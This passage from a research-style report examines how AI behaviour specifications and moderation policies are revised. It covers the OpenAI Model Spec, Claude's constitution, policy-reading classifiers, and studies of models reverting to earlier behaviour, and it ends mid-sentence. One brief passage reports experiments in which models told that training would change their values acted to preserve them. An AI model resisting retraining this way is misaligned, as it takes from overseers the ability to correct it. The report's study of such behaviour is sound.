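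The violation rates are also probably too high, because the method tended to drop qualifications when it extracted rules from the text. Half the test prompts in the comparison with GPT-5.5 put the model under adversarial pressure, whereas OpenAI's own test used everyday requests. The two results are therefore compatible, even though GPT-4o looks considerably worse in one of them.

### The October 2026 revision

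On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models have to use judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also retired most of its detailed style guidance so that models can adapt their style to what people prefer.

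Although the revision was extensive, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". Much of the rewriting would change few or no verdicts on an older model's answers.

| Change | Likely effect on verdicts about an older model |
|---|---|
| "The assistant" becomes "GPT" | None |
| OpenAI groups existing rules under five values | None, if the rules keep their meaning and authority |
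| Most detailed style rules go | Some old violations become acceptable; a model that ignores a person's preferred style may do worse |
| The rule on controlling side effects moves from root to user level | A change only where a user explicitly overrides the rule |
| A model must treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation | A model that acts recklessly because it suspects a test now clearly fails |

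The retired style rules show that a revision can improve an old model's score. Suppose the old Spec discouraged a format and GPT-4o used it anyway. If the new Spec allows it, an answer that used to be a violation now complies, though GPT-4o hasn't changed. A revision can also lower the score, if a model keeps to the old default when a user plainly wants something else. That should be less common, because most of the style rules were guidelines, which a model was already supposed to drop when the context called for it.

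Two of the other changes are harder to classify. A model that damages real files after mistaking its environment for a simulation arguably broke the earlier rule on side effects too, and if so, the new sentence only makes an old verdict explicit. Mowshowitz reports Claude Opus's assessment that the move from root to user level made no functional difference, given what users could already do. Researchers would have to test such cases under both versions to find out whether the verdicts differ.

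People also disagree about what counts as style. The old Spec had user-level sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", which OpenAI cut back in the same revision. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a stylistic preference. If he is right, the revision changed something more important than its announcement suggests. But a model that learned those principles would rarely break the new rules by being kind or curious, so even an important change in values might produce little measurable lag.

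*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. OpenAI had acknowledged the same about the March 2026 version. The statement would be true of any ambitious specification, so we can't tell from it how much of the present gap the revision caused.

### Rules that suit one model and not another

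The abuse team's old and new guidelines cover the same question about the same messages, whatever classifier the site uses. Some rules in a behaviour specification, by contrast, depend on what a model can do. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that it had written certain rules to make up for models' limited intelligence. For example, the Spec included advice for earlier models to show their working before answering a hard calculation. Later models learned to do this in training without the advice. In August 2026 the company removed guidance that it had written for models before its reasoning models and now considered outdated.

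The removed advice may still be right for earlier models such as GPT-4o, which may do better at a hard calculation if it works through the steps first. If we judged GPT-4o by a version without the advice, we might pass an answer that was only a guess, even though OpenAI would still want the model to show its working. The latest version describes what OpenAI wants from its latest models, which may differ from what it would now want from an older one.

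The mismatch between older models and newer rules matters as long as people use those models. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the model available to outside programmers. To assess such a model fairly, researchers would have to distinguish rules that OpenAI changed because it had learned something about good behaviour from rules it dropped because newer models no longer needed them. Only changes of the first kind create technical debt in Cunningham's sense.

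OpenAI says revisions usually come from public feedback, problems its staff notice, changes in higher-level policy, and new capabilities or products. Feedback and internal problems often lead to better understanding, but a change in policy may not. New capabilities often require rules on matters that earlier versions never covered, as when OpenAI added principles for agents in September 2025. A changelog that gave the cause of each revision would let outsiders estimate how much of the lag is debt.

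### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies less on specific rules. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but that a model can apply them badly in situations their writers didn't foresee. Anthropic therefore keeps a few "hard constraints" and otherwise prefers to develop the model's judgement. It says the document reflects "our current thinking".

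A document of general principles may go out of date more slowly than a list of rules, because principles can cover new situations without being revised. But when Anthropic does revise a principle, outsiders will find it harder to count the verdicts that changed. Two readers can usually agree on whether an answer contains more than one haiku, but they may disagree on whether a shift of emphasis from caution to helpfulness would change the right answer to a medical question.

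The results for Claude models raise the same difficulty as OpenAI's. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* broke the constitution into 205 testable statements and used an auditing model to test Claude in long adversarial conversations. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4 in May 2025, eight months before it published the constitution, so the 15.0% measures how far Sonnet 4 is from Anthropic's present position, not how well it followed the standard Anthropic had when it trained the model.

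Anthropic's own test addresses part of this problem. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of the report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, describes scenarios built around 40 areas where the constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. The test scores conversations on 15 dimensions from −3 to +3, with 0 for competent but unremarkable behaviour. A model that had learned the constitution's particular positions would therefore score higher than one that had only become better behaved in general, which would stay near 0. According to the companion page *Claude’s Constitution*, Mythos Preview scored highest of the four models compared on the overall spirit of the constitution.

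The test still doesn't show when Anthropic adopted each position. A low score for an older model could mean that Anthropic changed its mind after training it, or that training failed to teach something Anthropic already wanted. Researchers would need the earlier drafts to tell which happened. Further training may bring an older model closer to the newer standard, and Anthropic has experimented with training Sonnet 4 further on documents that agree with the constitution.

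### Public reporting of adherence

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a proposal from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan argues for more disclosure because a published specification is of limited use if the public can't tell whether models follow it. A developer might respond to criticism by changing the document but not the model. By the definitions used here, this would create lag and leave it unrepaired.

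Chan proposes that developers report test results for every behaviour in their specification, or explain why they haven't tested it. They would put these results in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and keep publishing results after release. They would also collect descriptions of serious violations in one place. They would explain how they get models to follow the specification, including how often they revise it and, in broad terms, how it shapes the training data.

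The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers submit their specifications to its AI Office. Chan thinks providers probably have to document adherence to them only for behaviours connected with systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation. When he made his proposal, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published specifications. Constantin reports that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

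The most useful change for measuring lag would be a small addition to each system card, naming the version of the specification that the developer used in training and giving the model's score on both that version and the latest. This would remove the main obstacle for outside researchers without revealing the training data. Developers could also publish their records of disagreements. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that a lasting disagreement about a constitution often leads to a later revision, and that without a record of the dispute, nobody can explain why the document was written as it was. Researchers could use such a record to choose test cases where a verdict is likely to change.

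Chan acknowledges that adherence reports have weaknesses. Outsiders may be unable to verify them, and a difference between 95% and 98% may mean little. A low score could reflect a behaviour that is hard to teach rather than a lack of effort. Pressure to report high scores could lead developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out behaviours they expect their models to get wrong.

Scoring models against several versions of the rules would help to show whether a developer has improved its model or weakened the rules. If the developer has improved the model, the new one should do better than the old one even under the old rules. If the developer has weakened the rules, the old model's score will rise under the new version without any retraining.

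## Keeping the definition in text the model reads

When OpenAI revises its Model Spec, the models it has already trained don't change. A developer could try to avoid this by keeping the changeable definition in a document instead of training it into the model. The model would be trained to apply whatever document it receives, and the developer would revise a category by editing the text.

### A classifier that receives the policy

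OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that work this way. OpenAI explains that an ordinary classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. A gpt-oss-safeguard model instead receives the developer's written policy along with each item. It explains how the policy applies, in text the developer can read, and then gives a verdict.

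An ordinary classifier computes f(x), where x is the message and the definition of abuse is built into f. A policy-reading classifier computes f(x, d), where d is the text of the definition. Replacing d changes the verdicts without changing f. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts applying a policy. This training is meant to give the model a general skill at applying policies instead of building one particular policy into its weights.

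Content moderators call a similar approach "policy as prompt" and usually apply it with a general-purpose language model. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) contrast it with the standard process, in which revising a guideline makes existing labels outdated and the data is "often impractical" to relabel.

### One added sentence

Suppose the abuse team had used a policy-reading classifier from the start, with its old guideline as the policy. After the meeting about mockery, someone adds a sentence: "It is also abuse when many members repeatedly ridicule the same person, even if no single message contains an insult." The site sends the updated policy to the classifier with the next thread, without anyone relabeling the 100,000 old messages or training a model.

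The new sentence can work only if the input contains what it refers to. If the site sends the model messages one at a time, no single message will show that thirty people are taking part, so the team has to send the whole thread. The team also has to check the rest of the policy for conflicts. If an old paragraph permits "jokes that contain no insult", it now contradicts the new sentence. The team still has to relabel its test messages to find out whether the sentence had the intended effect.

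### Accuracy and running cost

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives several policies at once and must apply all of them correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of items, compared with 32.5% for the model it was fine-tuned from, 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Training a model to apply policies helped, but even the best model failed on nearly half the items. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, but doesn't say by how much.

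Models that read a written policy have done well against at least one working moderation system. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models the written policy of the social network Bluesky and tested them on 1,000 random posts, about 27 of which the researchers had judged harmful. The best model, Gemini 3.5, found about two-thirds of the harmful posts, and 55% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Bluesky's own mix of automated tools and human moderators flagged no harmless posts but found only 12% of the harmful ones. Gemini scored 0.60 and Bluesky 0.22 on F1, which combines the share of harmful posts found and the share of flagged posts that were harmful into a score from 0 to 1.

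These figures are rough because the test included so few harmful posts. They also don't compare a model that reads the policy with a classifier trained on many good labels for the same policy. The researchers judged each post without its surrounding conversation, so the test provides little evidence about group mockery.

Models that read a policy cost more to run. In some launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to run Gemini on their 4,000 posts, many with images. At that rate, a site with a million posts a day would pay about $12,000 daily. Smaller models may cost less. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters scored 88.2 on a test with changing policies, while a much larger general-purpose model scored 88.8.

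The better choice for the abuse team depends on how much of the time its trained classifier is out of date. That classifier had an error rate of 4% before the revision and 9% after it. Suppose a policy reader would have an error rate of 7% under either guideline. If the trained classifier is out of date for a share t of the time, its average error rate is (4 + 5t)%, so it is more accurate overall than the policy reader when t is below 0.6. The team could also use both, switching to the policy reader after each revision until it has retrained the classifier.

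Another way to combine them is to have a classifier that needs little compute choose which items the policy reader examines, as OpenAI does in some fields. If the abuse team used its old classifier for this, the old definition could return, because the new sentence can't affect mocking threads that the classifier never passes on. OpenAI's first-stage classifiers are designed to catch nearly everything in a field. The abuse team would need a similarly broad filter, such as one that passes on every thread where many members reply to the same person.

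### Deliberative alignment

A developer could give a chatbot its entire specification with every conversation, but the extra text would slow the model down, and the model might overlook the relevant part. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text instead, so that it can recall the relevant rules while reasoning about a request.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but without safety training. For each practice conversation, it inserts the relevant part of the specification and has the model produce an answer, with reasoning that refers to the rules. It then deletes the inserted text and fine-tunes the model on the conversation, the reasoning and the answer, so the model learns to produce the same reasoning without being shown the specification. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from another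 model that can consult the policies.

This only partly avoids the lag. The deleted text is now in the weights, so if OpenAI revises a rule, the model will still recall the old one until it is trained again. But OpenAI generates the training examples automatically from the specification, without people labelling answers, so producing new ones takes much less work than relabelling the abuse team's messages.

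A model can also learn to reason from a policy without fully giving up its earlier behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven teacher models to train six student models to reason this way. The students learned the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers, which tended to resemble what they would have produced before the training. When the researchers generated eight answers to each request and chose the one least like the original model's, attacks on the students succeeded about 28% to 35% less often, depending on the test.

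The students had at most 14 billion parameters and learned from other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's models learned from their own. The old behaviour also came from the students' general training, not from an earlier version of the policy. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that correct reasoning about a new rule doesn't guarantee that the old behaviour has gone.

### New words read in the old sense

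Sending the current definition with every case means the model doesn't have to recall an older one, but it still interprets the definition using concepts it learned in training. If it learned a narrow concept of abuse, it might keep applying that concept even when given a wider definition.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by swapping the definitions of categories while keeping their names, so a model might receive the definition of a march under the name "rally". On protest reports from the Crowd Counting Consortium, the language model Mistral-7B gave the label that fitted the new definitions 10.75% of the time and the original label 55.80% of the time. Original labels also outnumbered newly correct ones on reports of political violence and on party manifestos, though most answers there matched neither.

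Fine-tuning on the original labels raised the share of original labels in the models' answers in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. The models' ordinary accuracy also improved, so a standard test would have shown only the benefit. The abuse team should therefore be wary of fine-tuning a policy reader on the team's 100,000 old labels, since this could teach it to ignore the new sentence.

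The experiment is a harder test than most real revisions. Small models had to apply familiar words against their ordinary meaning, whereas the abuse team is widening a word in a way many people would accept. Mishra and colleagues note that they tested swapped definitions, not new category boundaries.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did test boundaries, by showing models the same image under different policies, some of which allowed it and some of which didn't. For example, a medical site might permit nudity that a family site forbids. A model earns credit on the paper's "policy shift score", which is out of 100, only if it correctly changes its verdict when the policy changes. Llama Guard 4, a model specialised for safety, scored 1.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6. Newer models may do better, but ordinary accuracy wouldn't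 show it. One small model had an F1 of 61 out of 100 but a policy shift score of 2.4.

The abuse team could be misled in the same way. Its two guidelines differ on only 600 of the 10,000 sample messages, so a policy reader that ignored the new sentence but made no other mistakes would still be right on 94% of the sample. The team should run the policy reader on those 600 messages with each guideline and count how many verdicts change correctly.

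Song and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They trained a model on pairs in which the image was the same but one policy blocked it and the other allowed it. If s is the model's score for "unsafe", part of the penalty during training was

max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(allowing policy)])

where m is the smallest gap they would accept. A model that recognises risky images but ignores the policy gives the same score both times, so it incurs the full penalty m. The trained model had a policy shift score of 72.1, and 70.4 on policies it hadn't met in training. It had learned something about using policies in general, which is what the proposal requires.

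Training on a single fixed policy seems to have the opposite effect. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 4's own categories with the Bluesky policy, its F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.24 but stayed below the 0.44 of the general-purpose model it was based on. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a model that was trained on one extreme policy and then called everything safe, scoring 0% on the other policies.

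A few examples in the prompt can also help. When Mishra and colleagues added examples whose labels matched the swapped definitions, the models followed the new definitions much more often. Examples with the old labels had the opposite effect. If the abuse team's policy includes sample messages, the team should add some mocking threads marked abusive and remove any marked acceptable.

A model's verdicts can also change when a rule is reworded but its meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort 2,115 requests to a music service, using several versions of the same policy. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise one were almost equally accurate, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but they produced different verdicts on some requests. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that putting a policy in the prompt isn't stable enough on its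 own to provide the guarantees people expect from it.

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes relying on past cases instead. Its system finds stored cases similar to a new item and counts each one's current label as a vote. To change the policy, moderators relabel the stored cases. This makes verdicts less dependent on phrasing, but it brings back some of the relabelling that a written policy was supposed to avoid.

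### Definitions precise enough to apply

A longer definition leaves less for the model to fill in from its training. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) replaced each category's one-paragraph definition with a detailed document they call a constitution. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines of required elements, decision rules, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. To improve a constitution, they had models from different companies apply it to the same conversations. Where the models disagreed, an AI tool traced the disagreement to a passage in the constitution and drafted a correction for a person to review.

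For harassing intent, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on about 24 of every 1,000 conversations when they used the paragraph and on one in 1,000 when they used the full document. Models also agreed with each other more than people did. On non-violent crime, three people applying the same document were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. The people sometimes relied on intuition or chose a neighbouring category, which is understandable with documents this long.

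Models can agree and still be wrong. If several models learned from similar text that group ridicule is harmless banter, they could all misread the new sentence the same way, and comparing them wouldn't expose the mistake. Berlin and Swanda did find that the models' labels were closer to expert judgments with the full documents than with shorter definitions. The abuse team would need a similar check by people who understand why it changed the rule.

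Someone also has to work out what the definition should cover. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies whether AI can help make a vague concept explicit. Its format describes a concept as sentence patterns with slots. For mockery, a pattern might be "[several members] repeatedly answer [target] with [ridicule]", and the target slot might list an ordinary member, a moderator and a politician. The team would then have to decide whether ridiculing a politician counts.

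They compared a single prompt with a system of several AI agents that reviewed literature and simulated a discussion among experts. One expert scored the specifications of hate-based rhetoric and another scored those of digital empathy, each from 1 to 5. Both AI methods scored 3 or 4 for drawing fine distinctions, while specifications that the researchers had adapted from published work scored 1. But all three specifications of hate-based rhetoric scored only 1 for clarity. On digital empathy, the single prompt scored 4 for clarity and the multi-agent system scored 1. With one expert per concept, these scores can't show which method is better in general, but they suggest that AI is more reliable at listing distinctions than at defining them clearly.

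### When the meaning shifts under fixed wording

A written criterion can also change meaning while its wording stays the same. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, discuss this problem in training that uses rubrics, written criteria by which a grader scores a model's answers. They call it semantic drift and give three causes:

- The model's answers improve, so a criterion such as "factual accuracy" has to separate good answers from slightly better ones instead of right from wrong.
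- The model learns to satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its purpose.
- Developers update the grader during training, and the new grader applies the same words differently.

To measure drift, they propose keeping a fixed set of answers and scoring them again as training proceeds:

Drift = 1 − corr(s_t, s_0)

Here s_0 is the set of scores at the start, s_t is the set at a later step t, and corr is their correlation. Suppose a grader ranks five saved threads by hostility and puts a mocking thread last. Later it moves that thread to second and keeps the others in the same order. The rank correlation is 0.4, so the drift is 0.6.

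The measure misses some changes. If the grader starts adding a point to every thread's hostility score, the correlation stays at 1 and the drift is zero, although more threads may now reach the threshold for removal. A grader that never changes will also give the saved answers the same scores, so the measure can't detect a model that has learned to exploit the wording. Shan and Shao suggest checking for this exploitation by comparing rubric scores with people's preferences. They present semantic drift as their own synthesis of earlier work, and nobody has yet validated the measure.

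A policy reader with fixed weights doesn't drift in this way, but replacing it with a newer model has the same effect as updating a grader. The abuse team should therefore save a set of threads and compare the two models' verdicts on them before switching.

### Exceptions as ordinary debt

Written policies tend to grow. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Berlin and Swanda observe that exceptions accumulate until a full specification resembles "legal doctrine", and they warn that as the lists of exceptions lengthen, current models may not apply some documents faithfully. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest general-purpose model they tested, already had trouble applying exceptions. In 93% of its disagreements with Claude Opus, it flagged something that Opus had passed, typically because it matched a harmful keyword and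 ignored the exclusions that followed.

A longer policy can work better if the added text is informative. In Palla and colleagues' tests, a wordier version of the same policy did worst, but adding new facts and examples improved accuracy on average. Detailed rules also raised F1 by up to 25% in Majumdar and colleagues' tests. Problems arise when rules depend on one another. Suppose the abuse team exempts jokes about moderators, then makes an exception for moderators who have asked members to stop, then another for moderators who are also election candidates. Anyone adding a fourth rule has to work out how it interacts with the first three. Fowler described this kind of extra work, in a confusing program, as interest. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether models can resolve such dependencies, separately from whether they understand each rule alone.

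Some rules may no longer affect decisions. When Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 to cite the rules behind its decisions, it never cited 50.3% of Bluesky's 177 rules. Those rules may not have applied to the posts, and a model's citations may not reflect what determined its verdict. But a rule that no model cites over several months is a reasonable candidate for review.

Cunningham's method of repayment works again here, because people can read and reorganise a written policy in a way they can't with weights. Berlin and Swanda found their rules for harassment spread across a public description, a workbook for labellers and a prompt embedded in software. They merged these into one document, resolved the contradictions, and now regenerate the prompts, guidelines and tests from it whenever it changes. Palla and colleagues recommend recording each change to a prompt and the reason for it,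 as programmers do for code.

Reorganising a policy still carries a risk that reorganising code usually doesn't, because a model may respond differently to a reworded paragraph even when the meaning is the same. After a clean-up, the abuse team should run the old and new texts on the same saved threads and read every thread where the verdict changed. In each one, either someone accidentally altered a rule or the model responded to the phrasing.

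## Whether the lag makes alignment fixes harder over time

A written policy keeps part of a category outside the model, but developers still have to retrain when the model misreads the policy. If they keep updating the same model, the work might get harder each time. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Developers go on revising what they want after they have trained a model.
2. Updating an existing model leaves much of the old concept in place.
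3. What remains spreads into new training data, into the models that grade other models, and into systems that depend on the outputs.
4. Each later fix therefore costs more, holds less well or has more side effects than the one before.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec repeatedly since 2024, and the practitioners in Shankar's study changed their criteria while grading. There is also good evidence that the routes in premise 3 exist. GPT-5.5's training data contained mentions of goblins from earlier models' answers, and a classifier that chooses which messages moderators review can introduce its own errors into the records. Nobody has measured how much of an outdated concept is passed on this way. Premise 2 and the step to premise 4 need closer testing.

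### Three meanings of "harder"

A fix can be harder than the last one in three separate ways:

- **Cost:** it takes more new labels, training or staff time to reach a set accuracy on the revised cases.
- **Durability:** fewer of the corrected verdicts are still correct after the developers next train the model on something else.
- **Side effects:** more verdicts outside the revision go from right to wrong.

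A fix that is easy to make may not last. The abuse team might teach its classifier to recognize mockery with only 200 examples, then undo that when it trains the classifier to catch spam. Difficulty is also better measured in labels and hours than in money, because the price of running models is falling so fast that a fix could take more work each year and still be cheaper.

Premises 1 and 2 do not establish premise 4 by themselves. Suppose each revision makes another 6% of the classifier's verdicts outdated, and each round of retraining leaves a share r of the outdated verdicts uncorrected. If Rₙ is the percentage still outdated after round n, then

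Rₙ = r(Rₙ₋₁ + 6)

With r = 0.2, the leftover is 1.2% after the first round, 1.44% after the second and 1.49% after the third, and it never passes 1.5%. Old concepts persist, but the tenth fix is only slightly harder than the third. If r instead rises by 0.05 each round, the leftover reaches 3.6% after the fifth round and is still growing. The argument therefore needs evidence both that corrections are incomplete and that models become harder to correct.

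### Reversion towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they had after pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound is a fine-tuned model's quick return to that behaviour when it is trained in the opposite direction.

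To test resistance, they fine-tuned a model on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained the copies on one another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss (the error that training tries to reduce) than training the earlier copy to imitate the later one. The comparisons covered three datasets and three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The size of the gap varied widely, with losses of 0.167 and 0.235 in one comparison and 0.1719 and 0.1721 in another. The two directions also use different target texts, so part of the gap may arise because an earlier copy's answers are easier to predict.

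To test rebound, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. Rebound was stronger in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and after more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one).

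Ji and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to a program that compresses several files together and does best by favouring the largest. If the pretraining data are k times larger than the fine-tuning data, their theory predicts that a little further training disturbs the model's fit to the fine-tuning data roughly k times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes a particular distribution of text, an assumption they name as the main theoretical limitation.

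Under this theory, how hard an outdated concept is to replace depends on where the model learned it. If most text on the web treats group ridicule as harmless fun, a language model's lenient idea of mockery rests on a huge amount of pretraining text, and a few thousand new labels would have a weak hold by comparison. But if developers taught the outdated rule in an earlier round of fine-tuning, that rule has a weak hold too, and a new round should displace it easily. The theory therefore supports premise 2 for concepts from pretraining, but counts against it for rules that developers added later.

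Some updates change behaviour a great deal. *Thomson* (2026) describes a project that retrained existing models of two sizes to answer differently on contested geopolitical topics. The models gained about 75 points on a 100-point scale. Their general ability changed by no more than a point, and their refusals of unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points. Rival methods changed the answers less and weakened refusals more. One revision can't show a trend, and the scale measures only the models' answers, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that updates generally leave most of the old behaviour in place.

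### Alignment that reverses quickly and returns quickly

A model may retain traces of earlier training that don't show in its answers. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) looked for such traces in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a model towards one behaviour, such as safe answers, then towards the opposite, and then towards the first again.

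In the second stage, the models quickly returned to their starting behaviour, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. This worked in both directions, as models that had become broadly misaligned also improved after only a few steps of training on harmless answers.

Huang and colleagues derived a formula for how strongly a model tends to spring back. In the simplest case, where training on one example does not affect the others, it reduces to

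rebound = −a·C₊ + (1 − a)·C₋

Here a is the share of the model's answers that are good. C₊ and C₋ measure how concentrated the good and bad answers are, each as a sum of squared probabilities. A negative rebound pulls the model back towards bad answers. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good and C₋ is 0.1. If every good answer is the same stock refusal, C₊ is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If the good answers are spread evenly over ten wordings, C₊ is 0.1 and the rebound is only −0.08.

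The experiments supported this prediction. Models that learned safety from varied answers lost it more slowly than models that learned it from a fixed template, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Developers can therefore make a fix more durable by varying the examples, so the abuse team should collect many kinds of mocking thread instead of 500 near-copies of one.

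For the third stage, the researchers chose models whose scores had returned to about their original level. Models with a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster, an effect that Huang and colleagues call rehearsal priming. If a developer wants to restore a rule it once taught, the earlier training should make retraining faster.

But the effect can also favour the rule that developers are trying to remove. After the abuse team corrects its classifier, a small batch of old labels in a later training set might bring back the old verdicts on mockery unusually fast. Huang and colleagues similarly found that a few steps of bad training restored misalignment in models that had been misaligned and then repaired. This is the best evidence for premise 2, although it concerns a hidden trace and not the model's visible behaviour. They tested only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers)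 with limited data, and say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that passing tests before an update does not guarantee good behaviour after it. In some experiments, models that were told training would change their values have acted to preserve them.

### Longer pretraining and side effects

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After the researchers fine-tuned both to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on a test of reasoning, an effect they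 call catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The OLMo-1B copies came from a single training run in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, changed over time, so it was hard to separate its effect from that of longer training. Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every one. The effect of longer training remained. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights also did more damage to models with longer pretraining, so the problem was not specific to fine-tuning.

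The paper's experiments measured how much ability a model loses when someone changes it, not how much of an old concept survives, although its title seems to support premise 2. Less of the old concept may survive in an overtrained model. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied four models with a billion parameters each and concluded that overtrained models learn new features and forget old ones more readily. By this account, an outdated rule is easier to remove from an overtrained model, but removing it does more harm to the model's other abilities.

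Developers can reduce that harm. Rofin and colleagues traced overtraining to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining, and found that smaller steps in fine-tuning preserved more of a model's original abilities. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used a pretraining method that searches for weights where small changes do little damage. In a 60-million-parameter model, it cut forgetting after fine-tuning on code by 80%. Applied briefly to a billion-parameter model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, it cut forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%.

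Overtraining could make fixes harder from one generation of models to the next, but it doesn't make the tenth fix to a model harder than the first, because the amount of pretraining is the same for both. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-2-7B was pretrained on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. If the effect extends to models of that size, replacing an old model with a new one could increase the side effects of later fixes.

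The examples used for a fix can also cause side effects. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that behaviour learned as correct in one context can carry over to another where it is wrong. Adding general alignment data did not remove the problem, but adding data from the affected context did. If the abuse team trains its classifier to treat thirty people replying to one member as suspicious, it may also need harmless examples, such as thirty people wishing someone a happy birthday. Providing these examples adds work to every fix, but not necessarily more to later fixes than to earlier ones.

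### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The share r would rise if repeated training made a network worse at learning new things. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, as distinct from forgetting old lessons. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested for it by training networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses. The networks classified up to 88% of unseen photographs correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which is a much simpler model.

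Another of their experiments is closer to a developer revising a set of categories. An 18-layer network began with five image classes and received five more at a time until it had 100, while keeping all its old training images. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first, but it began to hurt after 40 classes. At 100 classes, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's.

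This is good evidence that r can rise, but the rise is avoidable. Ash and Adams's shrink-and-perturb method reduced the loss in the 100-class test. Continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny share of little-used units to random values, eliminated it. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have needed thousands of times more computation than training a single network.

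Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, have since tested small language models, with 5 to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens for each language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually got worse at it, but the larger ones took longer to do so. If P is the number of parameters, the decline began after about

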